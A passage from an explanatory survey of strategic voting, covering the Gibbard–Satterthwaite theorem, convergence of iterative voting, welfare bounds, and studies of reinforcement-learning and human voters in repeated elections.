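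The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that this problem is almost unavoidable. Its conditions are:

- There are at least three candidates, and each of them wins for some combination of ballots.
- Voters may submit any strict ranking of the candidates.
- The rule always picks exactly one winner and leaves nothing to chance.

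If such a rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, it is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's first choice always wins.

A group of voters is decisive if a candidate wins whenever every member ranks that candidate first. The whole electorate is decisive under a strategy-proof rule that allows any candidate to win. Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, proves the theorem by starting with the whole electorate and repeatedly finding a smaller decisive group.

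The proof relies on a consequence of strategy-proofness. If X wins and one voter then submits a new ranking with X at the top, X must still win. Otherwise, a voter who sincerely held the new ranking could get X, their favourite, by submitting the old one.

Now take a decisive group with at least two members, one of whom is Ann. Suppose Ann and everyone outside the group rank X first and Y last, while the rest of the group rank Y first and X last. Ninjbat shows that X or Y must win, since every voter ranks one of them first. If Y wins, the rest of the group has got its way against everyone else, which is enough to make it decisive without Ann. If X wins, Ninjbat introduces a third candidate, Z, and changes the rankings step by step until everyone except Ann ranks X last. Strategy-proofness ensures that X still wins, so Ann is decisive alone. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating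 the argument leads to a single decisive voter, who is the dictator.

With two candidates there is no Z, and majority rule is strategy-proof because voting against one's favourite can only help the other candidate. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice also gives nobody a reason to lie, but the theorem does not cover this rule because the result depends on chance. If candidates are arranged on a line from left to right and voters always prefer candidates closer to their own favourite, electing the median voter's favourite is strategy-proof too. The theorem does not apply in this case because the rankings voters can have are limited.

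Gibbard's more general theorem covers any game form in which chance plays no role, including votes whose ballots aren't rankings. Unless the form has a dictator or at most two possible outcomes, some player will have preferences for which no action is best regardless of what the others do.

The theorem guarantees only that a voter can gain by lying in at least one situation, which could be rare or hard to recognise. The voter may also need to know how everyone else will vote. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that if a rule is far from a dictatorship and all three candidates have a reasonable chance of winning, a randomly chosen voter who submits a random false ranking gains with non-negligible probability. This makes it harder to dismiss manipulation as rare, although real voters' preferences are not random.

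Strategic voting can also help the group, which the theorem does not rule out. When voter 5 switches from C to B, the Condorcet winner replaces a candidate whom most voters rank last. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* describes a similar case in the Roman senate, where Pliny called for a plurality vote on three proposals. In the notes' version, 102 senators favour the first proposal, 101 the second and 100 the third. The last 100 like the first proposal least, so they vote for the second, which wins. The second proposal would also have beaten either alternative in a two-way vote.

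### Groups of voters and weighted voting games

A Nash equilibrium requires only that no voter can gain by changing their ballot alone. In *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*, Meir, Polukarov and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, the strong equilibrium, in which no group of voters can gain by changing their ballots together. In the five-voter election, only B can win in a strong equilibrium, because whenever A or C is winning, at least three voters prefer B and can elect B by voting together. For example, voters 1, 3 and 4 can overturn the equilibrium in which C wins, but they have to find each other, agree on B and trust each other to keep the agreement.

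Cooperative game theory assumes such agreements are enforceable. One of its standard models, the weighted voting game, is easy to confuse with a voting game because of its name. Each player has a weight wᵢ, and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least a quota q. Players don't rank candidates or cast ballots. The model describes which coalitions can win and how much power each member has.

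*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a parliament with three parties holding 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two of them have a majority, so the smallest party is as useful a partner as either of the others. The Shapley value measures each party's power. If the parties join a coalition one by one, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. In this setting, "pivotal" describes a member whose departure would make a winning coalition lose, rather than a voter who could elect someone else by changing their ballot.

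Bachrach and colleagues also trained independent learners to bargain in weighted voting games. An agent proposed a team and a division of one unit of reward. If everyone on the team accepted, the game ended. Otherwise, a randomly chosen agent made the next proposal. The agents' average shares came close to their Shapley values. Non-cooperative learning can therefore lead to the division that cooperative theory predicts, although here the rules made every accepted deal binding.

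### Is voting cooperative?

An election is non-cooperative in the game-theoretic sense if nobody can enforce promises about how to vote, and a secret ballot makes such promises harder to check. Whether it is cooperative in the machine-learning sense depends on the voters' preferences. If all voters rank the candidates the same way, they share a goal and need only avoid a bad equilibrium, such as the unanimous vote for D. If two voters disagree over two candidates, their interests are directly opposed.

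The five-voter election is mixed-motive. Voters 3, 4 and 5 all want to defeat A, but they disagree about whether B or C should win. Voters 1 and 2 want A to win, but they agree with voters 3 and 4 that B is better than C.

A team with a single goal can also use voting. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* describes an approach, going back to Condorcet, in which one answer is correct and each ballot is a noisy estimate of it. If five sensors report whether a road is blocked, and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. The sensors' reports differ only because some of them are wrong, whereas the five voters could disagree even if they knew everything about the candidates.

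## Where do voters end up when they revise their ballots in turn?

In the five-voter election, sincere ballots elect A, although voter 5 could elect B by switching from C. If everyone votes once and at the same time, voter 5 may not find this out until after the election. In iterative voting, voters see the current scores and, one at a time, may change their ballots until nobody wants to. Committees that take straw votes and colleagues who pick a meeting date in an online poll do something similar.

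Meir and colleagues set out the standard model in 2010. Voters know the current scores but not each other's preferences. They treat every round as if it were the last, so they change their ballots only if this immediately produces a winner they prefer. Under plurality, a voter's best reply is to vote for their favorite among the candidates their vote could make the winner.

In the five-voter election, voters 1 and 2 already have the winner they want. If voter 3 or voter 4 moved from B to C, A would still win, this time in a tie with C. Only voter 5 can improve the result. Once voter 5 switches to B, B wins by 3 to 2, and no single voter can get a better result by switching.

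The election has another equilibrium in which voters 3, 4 and 5 all back C, but voters who start with sincere ballots never reach it. The outcome depends heavily on the starting ballots, because if everyone started by voting for the hated candidate D, they would all keep voting for D.

### Why the revisions stop

Meir and colleagues proved that iterative plurality always reaches a Nash equilibrium from any starting ballots if voters move one at a time, they use best replies, their votes count equally, and a fixed order of candidates breaks ties.

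Meir later gave a short proof for voters who start by voting sincerely. A candidate is in the race if they are winning or would win with one more vote. Voters move only to the candidate they like best among those in the race. The current winner's supporters either rank that candidate first or have already chosen them as the best one available, so they have no reason to switch. The winning score therefore never falls, and a candidate who drops out of the race can't get back in.

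As the race narrows, each time a voter moves, they switch to a candidate they like less than their current one. With m candidates, a voter can switch at most m − 1 times, so n voters can make at most n(m − 1) moves. For five voters and three candidates, the limit is ten moves.

The ten drivers' switches had to stop for a different reason, which was that every switch lowered the quantity Φ. Plurality has no such quantity if voters may make any change that improves the winner. Suppose one voter always votes for A, voter 1 ranks A over B over C, and voter 2 ranks C over B over A. Voters 1 and 2 start by voting for B and C, so A wins a three-way tie. They can then go round in a circle:

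1. Voter 2 moves to B, and B wins.
2. Voter 1 moves from B to C. This creates another three-way tie, which A wins.
3. Voter 2 moves to C, and C wins.
4. Voter 1 moves back to B, and A wins the original tie again.

In the second step, voter 1 helps A by voting for C, the candidate they like least. The best-reply condition rules this out, because voter 1 could have voted for A directly.

### Moving at the same time

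Suppose candidate C has two fixed votes, voter 1 ranks A over B over C, and voter 2 ranks B over A over C. If both vote sincerely, C wins with two votes to one each for A and B. Either voter could defeat C by switching to the other's favorite, which would create a tie that C loses. But if both switch at once, they swap ballots and C still wins. They can repeat this forever, like drivers who all react to yesterday's traffic.

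In larger elections, simultaneous changes usually settle quickly. In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) let all voters respond to the same poll at once. Each voter allows for a tiny chance that any other ballot will change, which gives them a reason to prefer one ballot even when, judging by the poll, their vote won't matter. If voters start out sincere and the top two candidates are each at least four votes ahead of every other candidate, then after one round every voter backs whichever of those two they prefer and stays there.

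When the race is closer, voters may never settle. In one example with six voters, A, B and C start with two votes each. The supporters of A and B all like C almost as much as their favourite, so they move to C. Meanwhile, C's own two supporters leave, one for A and one for B, making the score 1–1–4. Those two then return to C, making it 0–0–6. The supporters of A and B then go back to their favourites, and the score is 2–2–2 again. Weigel and colleagues also construct longer cycles, including one with 27 voters in which the poll repeats every five rounds and the individual ballots every ten.

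Letting groups coordinate their changes doesn't guarantee a stable result either. In *Complexity of (Non-)Convergence in Iterative Voting*, Goldberg, Mavronicolas and Wąs (2026) let any group switch their votes together to a new winner whom they all prefer. They give a five-voter election in which some set of ballots elects the Condorcet winner and no group would want to change it. Voters who start out sincere can never reach those ballots, and they keep revising forever because some group always has a reason to switch.

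### Other voting rules

Under the Borda rule, two voters who take turns revising their ballots can end up in a cycle. *Convergence of Iterative Voting* (Lev and Rosenschein, 2012) gives an example in which voter 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, D from best to worst, and voter 2 ranks them C, D, B, A. The first row of the table shows their sincere ballots.

| Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2's ballot | Points for A, B, C, D | Winner |
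|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C, D, B, A | 3, 3, 4, 2 | C |
| B, A, D, C | C, D, B, A | 2, 4, 3, 3 | B |
| B, A, D, C | D, C, A, B | 3, 3, 2, 4 | D |
| A, B, C, D | D, C, A, B | 4, 2, 3, 3 | A |

Each voter who changes their ballot gets a winner they prefer. After the last row, voter 2 returns to the sincere ballot and C wins again. The argument used for plurality fails here because a Borda voter can take points away from the current winner by ranking that candidate lower. The winning score doesn't rise, and candidates who seemed beaten can still win.

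Lev and Rosenschein proved that Borda can cycle under any tie-breaking rule. Under veto, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against them wins. Veto converges if ties are broken by a fixed order. Without a fixed order, even plurality can cycle. Reyhani and Wilson, in *Best Reply Dynamics for Scoring Rules*, independently proved that veto converges. They also found that, with three candidates, plurality and veto are the only rules based on points for each ballot position that are guaranteed to converge.

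### The dynamic price of anarchy

The ordinary price of anarchy says little about plurality, because its worst equilibrium can elect a candidate whom everyone hates. Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), in *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?*, therefore consider only the equilibria that voters can reach through best replies from sincere ballots. Their dynamic price of anarchy is the largest possible value of

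(sincere score of the sincere winner) / (sincere score of the final winner)

over all possible preferences and orders of moves. The score comes from the voting rule itself, so under plurality it is the number of voters who rank the candidate first.

| Rule | How much worse the final winner can be |
|---|---|
| Plurality | At most one point below the sincere winner |
| Veto, three candidates | At most one point below the sincere winner |
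| Veto, four or more candidates | The ratio can grow at least in proportion to the number of candidates |
| Borda, four or more candidates | The ratio can grow at least in proportion to the number of voters |

The result for plurality holds because the field of contenders narrows as voters revise their ballots. A candidate who starts two votes behind is never a contender, so they can't win later. With 300 voters and three candidates, the ratio is at most 1.02.

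Outcomes can be much worse under veto. In Brânzei and colleagues' construction with ten candidates and 377 voters, only two voters rank the sincere winner last, but a series of best replies can elect a candidate whom 337 voters rank last.

These bounds compare the final winner with the sincere winner under the same rule, but the sincere winner may itself be a poor choice. In the five-voter election, A and B are each the first choice of two voters, so the ratio is 1, even though three voters rank A last and none rank B last. The ratio can likewise fail to reflect a large loss.

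### Large losses and small average gains

Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, kept the plurality rule but measured welfare by how highly voters rank the winner. Every voter gets u₁ if their first choice wins, u₂ if their second choice wins, and so on. They proved that the greatest possible loss of total welfare grows in proportion to the number of voters. With n voters and m candidates, this loss is at least (u₂ − uₘ)(n/m − 2) when n is more than twice m.

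Their construction gives the following election when there are 98 voters and three candidates:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | A | C | B |
| 33 | B | A | C |
| 15 | C | A | B |
| 17 | C | B | A |

Candidates A and B start with 33 votes each and C with 32, and A wins the tie. A supporter of C who prefers B to A then switches to B, one who prefers A to B switches to A, and the two groups keep alternating. The 15 who prefer A run out first, so B wins by 49 to 48, with one voter still backing C. If a first choice is worth 2 and a second choice 1, total welfare has dropped from 114 to 83. By Brânzei and colleagues' measure, the loss is zero, because A and B have equal numbers of first choices. With about ten times as many voters in the same proportions, the welfare loss is about ten times as large.

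Such elections may be rare. Kavner and Xia also found that when each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others, revising ballots raises expected welfare, even if an adversary chooses the order of moves.

The gain comes from elections in which two candidates are almost tied. Revision then works like a runoff, because voters whose favourite can't win choose between the two leaders. Sincere plurality doesn't count those voters' preferences between the leaders, so revision improves the result when most of them prefer the candidate who was losing. With a hundred times as many voters, near-ties are about ten times rarer, but the typical majority among voters whose favourite can't win is about ten times larger. The expected total gain from near-ties stays roughly constant, so the gain per voter shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

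Revision lowers average welfare for some distributions of preferences. Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, studied electorates in which each voter has probability p of ranking A over B over C and the same probability of ranking B over C over A. Otherwise the voter ranks C first and is equally likely to rank A or B second. If p is between 0.4 and 0.5 and the number of voters is even, revision lowers expected welfare. If p is between one third and 0.4, or the number of voters is odd, revision raises it.

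B usually gives much higher welfare than A in these electorates, because A's supporters rank B second while B's supporters rank A last. In close elections, revision sometimes changes the winner from A to B and sometimes from B to A. The resulting welfare gains and losses are large but nearly cancel out, so a small detail, such as whether the number of voters is odd or even, can determine which is greater on average.

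Kavner and Xia acknowledge that the assumption that all rankings are equally likely is widely considered unrealistic, and describe the evidence from simulations and human experiments as inconclusive. Meir's survey reports simulations in which revising plurality ballots improved the result by most measures. It also describes simulations of other rules by Koolyk, Lev and Rosenschein, in *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, in which revision had mixed effects on welfare. The claim that self-interested revision improves elections is therefore best supported for plurality, and even there it holds only on average.

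### How much the order of moves matters

The winner may depend on the order in which voters revise their ballots. In *On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections*, Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues call a candidate a possible iterative winner if the candidate wins under some order of moves, and a necessary iterative winner if the candidate wins under every order. In the five-voter election, B is a necessary winner because only one move is available.

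Mousseau and colleagues give another election with five voters in which any of the four candidates can win:

| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, D, B |
| 2 | B, A, C, D |
| 3 | C, B, A, D |
| 4 | D, B, A, C |
| 5 | D, C, A, B |

D starts with two votes and the other candidates with one each. If voter 2 moves first, to A, then A wins the tie with D and no other voter can improve the result for themselves. If voter 3 moves first, to B, voter 1 can respond by moving to D, and D wins. But if voter 5 responds instead, by moving to A, voter 4 can then move to B, and B wins. C wins if voter 1 moves to C, voter 4 to B and voter 5 to C. Whoever controls the order in which these voters may log in can therefore choose the winner without changing anyone's preferences.

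Such an extreme case is possible with any number of candidates that is four or more, but with three candidates, there can be at most two possible winners. It also seems to be rare. Mousseau and colleagues simulated elections with five to 15 voters and three to five candidates, keeping only those in which someone wanted to change their ballot. The average number of possible winners was always below 1.6, and most elections had just one.

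Checking whether a candidate is certain to win is computationally easy, but checking whether they can win is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large elections. This may make it harder to plan how to manipulate the order, though it offers little protection in a committee of five.

Mousseau and colleagues also prove that, under two standard models of random preferences, revision makes plurality more likely to elect the Condorcet winner when there are many more voters than candidates. This result weights every sequence of moves equally, so it doesn't cover cases where an organiser picks the sequence.

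### What the favourable results assume

The models assume short-sighted voters, who can miss a better result. In another of Mousseau and colleagues' examples, Ann ranks B over C over A, Ben ranks A over B over C, and Cal ranks C over B over A. Sincere ballots produce a three-way tie, which A wins. If Ann moves first, she switches to C, and C wins. If Cal moves first, he switches to B, and B wins, who is both Ann's favourite and the Condorcet winner.

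Ann and Cal would therefore each do better to wait for the other. If both wait until voting closes, the winner is A, which they both rank last. Short-sighted voters avoid this standoff because they take the first improvement they see. More sophisticated voters might get stuck in it, so results about short-sighted voters may not apply to them.

The standard model also assumes that voters know the exact scores and revise their ballots only when a single vote can change the winner. This rarely happens with many voters. Mousseau and colleagues calculate that, if there are three candidates and every set of vote totals is equally likely, nobody has a reason to revise their ballot in at least 68% of elections with 10 voters and at least 82% with 20. The process is therefore more useful to a small committee than to a national electorate, unless voters allow for some uncertainty, as in Weigel and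 colleagues' model.

Finally, the welfare results assume that a first choice is worth the same to every voter, as is a second choice, and so on. Under this assumption, the move from A to B in the five-voter election is an improvement. But if voters 1 and 2 care far more about the result than the other three, A can be the better winner. In that case, voter 5 still gains by switching to B, and the revisions stop at the same place, but total welfare falls because voter 5 doesn't take into account the loss to voters 1 and 2.

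## What do reinforcement learners do as voters?

Voters in the standard model of iterative voting know the current scores and work out which candidates they could elect. A reinforcement learner doesn't need the scores. It casts a ballot, finds out who won and treats its utility for the winner as the reward for that ballot. Over many elections, it learns to prefer the ballots that have earned the highest average reward.

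### A reward that rarely depends on the ballot

The learner can update its estimates with the same one-line rule as other independent learners. Its reward is local because it doesn't include how other voters feel about the result. The reward is still about as noisy as a shared one, since the winner depends on everyone's ballots and only a pivotal voter can change the outcome.

In the earlier election with 101 voters and two candidates, a voter was pivotal about 8% of the time if the others chose by coin toss. Suppose that voter gets a reward of 1 when their favourite wins and 0 otherwise. Voting for the favourite then earns 0.54 on average, and voting for the other candidate earns 0.46. The voter has to try each ballot more than 300 times for this difference to equal two standard errors. If each of the others backs the front-runner with probability 60%, that number of tries rises to about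 1,600.

A learner can also abandon a good ballot after a defeat it could not have prevented. In the five-voter election, for example, voters 3 and 4 like B best and C second, and voter 5 likes C best. Suppose all five value their first, second and last choices at 2, 1 and 0. Each voter initially estimates a ballot's value as the average reward it would bring if the others voted at random. It always casts the ballot with the highest estimate and uses a learning rate of 0.1.

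All five voters begin by voting sincerely, and A wins the tie. Voters 3 and 4 receive no reward, so their estimate for B drops from 1.22 to 0.89 in three rounds. Their estimate for C is still 0.93, so both switch to C. Voter 5 is still voting for C, and C wins by 3 to 2. If the voters had started from the same ballots but taken turns switching to their best reply, B would have won.

Neither voter 3 nor voter 4 alone could have defeated A, so voting for B had not made their result worse, but the update lowered their estimate for B anyway. C may not keep winning, because voters 1 and 2 now lose every round and will soon try other ballots. If the voters could see the vote totals, they could calculate what each alternative ballot would have achieved, much as a difference reward does.

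### Plurality voters who see only the winner

Airiau, Grandi and Perotto (2017), in *Learning Agents for Iterative Voting*, tested whether groups of reinforcement learners can make good decisions. Each agent had a private ranking of the candidates. The agents voted simultaneously in repeated plurality elections and found out only who had won.

Each agent treated voting as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown average payouts. Here, the machines are the candidates the agent can vote for. The agents explored with a rule called optimistic greedy. In its standard form, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but all the estimates start unrealistically high. The first few votes for a candidate usually bring less than expected, so that candidate's estimate falls and the agent tries another.

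The main result comes from *Interaction and Expressivity in Collective Decision-Making* (Grandi, 2022), which reports a simulation with nine voters and seven candidates. It used 7,331 sets of rankings that had a Condorcet winner, drawn from an urn model in which a ranking becomes more likely for later voters once one voter has it. After about 300 rounds, the learners elected the Condorcet winner in roughly 85% of cases, which was better than standard iterative voting and many classical voting rules. They were slow to overtake these methods, though. They needed 50 to 100 rounds to match the Borda rule, according to *Can AI and Democracy Be Reconciled?* (Grandi, 2024).

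Airiau and colleagues also judged the winners by their Borda scores. They conclude that the learners' decisions are about as good as those of well-known voting procedures, and that they stay good with more voters or candidates.

Agents can find a Condorcet winner without ever seeing a vote count, possibly because whenever another candidate wins, a majority would prefer the Condorcet winner. Those voters receive lower rewards than they could have had, so their estimates fall and they keep trying other ballots. When the Condorcet winner is in office, no majority prefers any single alternative.

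The learners still failed to elect the Condorcet winner in about 1,100 of the 7,331 elections. Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head victories, would have elected the Condorcet winner in every one of these from a single round of sincere rankings. Three hundred rounds are also far too many for a human committee, although software agents could complete them in moments.

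### Three measures that nobody wants together

Voters who decide several yes/no questions at once can face a worse problem than a poor plurality winner. *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting*, Liekah's 2019 master's thesis, supervised by Grandi, gives an example with three voters and three proposals. In the table, 110 means the first two proposals pass and the third fails.

| Points | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
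|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 110 | 101 | 011 |
| 6 | 101 | 011 | 110 |
| 5 | 011 | 110 | 101 |
| 4 | 001 | 010 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 010 |
| 2 | 010 | 001 | 001 |
| 1 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 0 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

Each voter wants two proposals to pass. If everyone votes for their favourite combination, each proposal gets two votes out of three, so all three pass. Everyone ranks that result last. If any two of the proposals had passed, the average score would have been 6.

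Voter 1 can fix this alone by also voting against the second proposal. The result is then 101, which gives the three voters 6, 7 and 5 points, and none of them can gain by changing their ballot. But if all three make their best reply to the original result at the same time, they each drop a different proposal and nothing passes, which everyone ranks second to last. If they all reply again, all three proposals pass once more.

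Liekah simulated groups of three to 15 learners voting simultaneously on three, four or six questions. Every combination of answers was a separate ballot, so six questions gave each voter 64 to choose from. The voters repeated each election 2,000 times and learned only from their own rewards. Liekah averaged the results over 500 such runs.

Some voters cast a random ballot 10% of the time. Others used an upper confidence bound (UCB), which means choosing the ballot a with the highest value of

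V(a) + √(ln t / N(a))

where t is the number of rounds so far and N(a) is how often the voter has cast that ballot. The second term is a bonus for ballots the voter has rarely tried.

Liekah also compared two rewards based on the same rankings. The linear reward was the voter's points for the result, from 7 down to 0 with three questions. The exponential reward was 1/2 for the voter's first choice, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. Liekah always measured success by the average number of points.

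With the linear reward, learning with at least one exploration method raised this average in every setting. UCB did best with three questions, while occasional random ballots worked well even with six. Larger groups took longer to improve, which fits the earlier point about pivotal voters. If everyone votes at random, a voter decides a given question half the time in a group of three, but only 21% of the time in a group of 15.

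The exponential reward worked much less well. Groups of three that cast occasional random ballots soon did well on three or four questions, but groups of three facing six questions hardly improved, and the same was true of groups of 15. UCB was slow throughout because its bonus doesn't shrink when the rewards do. After 1,000 rounds spread evenly over eight ballots, the bonus for each is about 0.24, while the gap between a voter's second and third choices is only 0.125. The voter therefore keeps exploring long after it would have settled on a ballot under the linear reward, where the gaps are 1.

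The low scores may also partly reflect the voters' reward function. The exponential reward is large for a voter's first choice but differs little between their fourth and their eighth, so voters have less reason to seek the compromises that score well on average points.

### A single voter with a poll

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, studied elections in which one voter is strategic and the rest vote sincerely. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks to choose the strategic voter's ballot, with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received that voter's utilities and one of six kinds of limited information about the other voters.

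For each training election, a program first computed which rankings would serve the voter best, and the network learned to pick one of them. This was not reinforcement learning, because the network never had to discover by trial and error whether its ballot mattered. The experiment tests whether a voter could use limited information to recognise a lie that would help it, which is easier than learning from results alone.

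The most useful information was often simple. A majority matrix shows which candidate would win each two-way contest, but not by how much. In two of the three ways Holliday and colleagues simulated preferences, sufficiently large networks could use this matrix to gain, on average, under all eight voting rules tested. Knowing the exact margins helped substantially only under Borda and a related rule. Knowing how many voters ranked each candidate first, which is closer to what an ordinary opinion poll reports, was much less useful. With six candidates, it let the networks gain under plurality but hardly at all under the other rules.

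The networks could gain much more from lying under some voting rules than under others. Borda was highly vulnerable, probably because a voter can often succeed just by ranking their favourite's main rival last. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, was much more resistant. A voter with full information could gain a lot from lying under instant runoff, but the networks could rarely learn how to do so from partial information.

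Overall, the most resistant rules were Minimax and Split Cycle, both of which always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, Split Cycle ignores the narrowest victory in the cycle. When voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks could not gain under either rule.

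Computational difficulty gave less protection. Under Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, working out how to elect a chosen candidate is NP-hard if the number of candidates can grow. But a voter can benefit on average without solving the hardest cases, and the networks learned to do so in two of the three preference models.

Holliday and colleagues leave open how these lies affect the other voters, and the answer can depend on how one measures the outcome. In the earlier Borda example, one voter elects A instead of B by ranking B last. This lowers welfare, measured by sincere Borda scores, from 7 to 6. But it also elects the Condorcet winner, because three of the five voters rank A first.

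### Choosing a committee

The largest of these experiments is in *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty* (Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki, 2026), which simulated elections with up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. Voters chose a committee by approving as many candidates as they liked. Every voter was an independent deep reinforcement learner whose reward was its utility from the elected committee.

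When voters knew everyone's preferences and the elections were set up so that lying could help them, the agents learned to lie. They often withheld approval from their own favourite. This makes sense under a rule such as sequential proportional approval voting, which fills the seats one at a time and gives less weight to voters who already have an approved candidate on the committee. Suppose there are two seats and ties are broken alphabetically. Four voters approve only X, two only Y and three only Z. Ann likes X best and Y second. If she approves both, X wins the first seat, her vote for Y then counts half, and Z beats Y by 3 to 2.5. If she approves only Y, X still wins the first seat, and Y ties with Z at 3 and takes the second.

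If Ann approves both X and Y, X wins the first seat with five votes. Her approval of Y then counts for only half a vote, and Z wins the second seat by 3 to 2.5. If she hides her support for X and approves only Y, X still wins the first seat with four votes. Y ties with Z at three votes and takes the second seat, so Ann gets both her preferred candidates.

When voters knew only their own preferences and the general pattern of everyone else's, they stopped trying such tricks. A voter who doesn't know whether a candidate they like is safe may help defeat that candidate by withholding support. Voters instead learned to approve only their top k candidates, with k depending on the rule and the size of the committee. This cutoff strategy is honest in the sense that voters never approve a candidate while leaving out one they like better.

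The resulting strategies were approximate equilibria, in which a voter could gain at most 0.05 in utility by switching strategies. This is a fairly loose standard. Each voter's utilities added up to 1, so with 20 candidates and evenly spaced utilities, electing the favourite is worth about 0.1, or twice the permitted gain.

The committees also met several standard tests of proportional fairness. Justified representation, for example, applies when a group of voters is large enough to deserve a seat and all its members approve the same candidate. At least one member of the group must then have an approved candidate on the committee. With 40 voters and ten seats, a group of four is large enough. All the committees in the experiments passed this test, even though some of the voting rules don't guarantee it.

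But the voters usually approved too few candidates to maximize total welfare. Approving a fifth or sixth choice may help elect someone many other people like, but it can also keep a candidate the voter prefers from winning a seat. The voter's reward includes that loss but leaves out most of the benefit, as in the public-goods games that language models played.

Bürgermeister and colleagues then tested requiring voters to approve a minimum number of candidates, set at 40% of the committee size, rounded down (four for a committee of ten). Across 576 experiments, this minimum raised welfare in about half and lowered it in 3%. Lower minimums never reduced welfare but helped less. The requirement made little difference under a voting rule designed mainly to give each voter one acceptable representative, where voters had strong reasons to approve very few candidates.

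This test simplified the voters' choice by letting them decide only how far down their ranking to approve, so they always had to approve their top candidates. Real voters who had to fill four places might approve two favourites and two candidates with no chance of winning, which would meet the requirement without helping anyone find a compromise.

### Why learning helps some elections more than others

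The plurality results look better than the committee results partly because the studies use different standards. Airiau and colleagues' learners did well compared with ordinary voting procedures, although they missed about one Condorcet winner in seven. Bürgermeister and colleagues' voters consistently did better than voters choosing at random but fell short of the best possible cutoff.

The voting rule also determines how much learning can improve outcomes. Sincere plurality ballots don't record second choices, and separate votes on three proposals don't record which combinations people want. Learners can partly compensate by moving away from ballots that lead to bad results. With approval voting, a sincere ballot can already include compromise candidates, but self-interest leads voters to leave them off.

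Repeated elections with the same voters give learners information that a single election does not. In the studies by Airiau and colleagues and by Liekah, the same voters met repeatedly with the same preferences, so their rewards gradually reflected what that group would accept. In the committee elections with private preferences, agents trained on many different electorates and then had to vote without knowing which one they faced. They could learn a cutoff that worked well on average, but they couldn't adjust it to the other voters in a given election.

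Even with repetition, a local reward serves the group only to the extent that voters' interests overlap. In Liekah's example, all three voters gain from leaving the result in which everything passes, so learning for oneself helps everyone. In the five-voter election, interests conflict. If voters 1 and 2 felt more strongly about A, their larger rewards would make their estimates larger but wouldn't give either of them a second vote, so the other three could still learn to defeat A.

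### What simulated voters leave out

All four studies generated their voters' preferences by computer, usually with a formula that sets how similar the rankings are. Real electorates may contain close-knit factions, or a minority with very strong feelings, that these formulas rarely produce. The simulated voters also never change their minds, although people often do during a long discussion. The learners in repeated elections receive a reward after every round, while in a real series of straw votes only the final result counts. People could therefore experiment freely in the early rounds, or use them to mislead each other.

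Grandi, Lang and colleagues tested repeated voting with people in *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda*. Groups of three, five or seven voted on two yes/no questions and saw the totals after each round. They stopped once the same result had occurred three times, or after 12 rounds. Average welfare rose significantly in four of the five elections that used repeated voting. People therefore needed far fewer rounds than the plurality learners, but they also had more information and only four possible results.

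When one answer could lead to a voter's best or worst result and the other led to something in between, between 63% and 82% of these participants took the gamble. A simulation might miss this consistent habit. The participants' preferences were artificial, however, because the experimenters decided how much each result would pay.

The benefit also depends on which elections researchers choose. A similar experiment by Meir, Gal and Tal in 2020 found no significant improvement in welfare. *Interaction and Expressivity in Collective Decision-Making* suggests that the elections in the 2020 experiment had less room for improvement.

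Evidence about repeated voting with real preferences is so far only anecdotal. Boudou, Colley and Grandi (2022), in *Itero*, describe two trials of an online platform where everyone can change their vote at once. When their research group chose a logician to name a meeting room after, the winner changed several times before people settled on one name. In a vote for the best talk at a workshop, the winner was clear from the first round, and people then used their remaining votes to make sure every other speaker got at least a few.

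Basing simulations on actual elections can also make them more realistic. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) applied multi-agent reinforcement learning to two elections in which residents chose public projects to fund. It found that moving votes towards cheaper projects could make the results fairer and more satisfying. But it stresses that the model of how voters decide has to suit the setting, and proposes inferring that model from past results.

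Real voters may not behave like fully trained learners. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) analysed 115 small elections in which groups of four people chose one member to take a quiz that would determine the group's payout. Participants ranked the others and rated their own willingness to lead, which let them withdraw from consideration. In about 70% of the elections, at least one person could have got a result they preferred by changing their vote or their rating.
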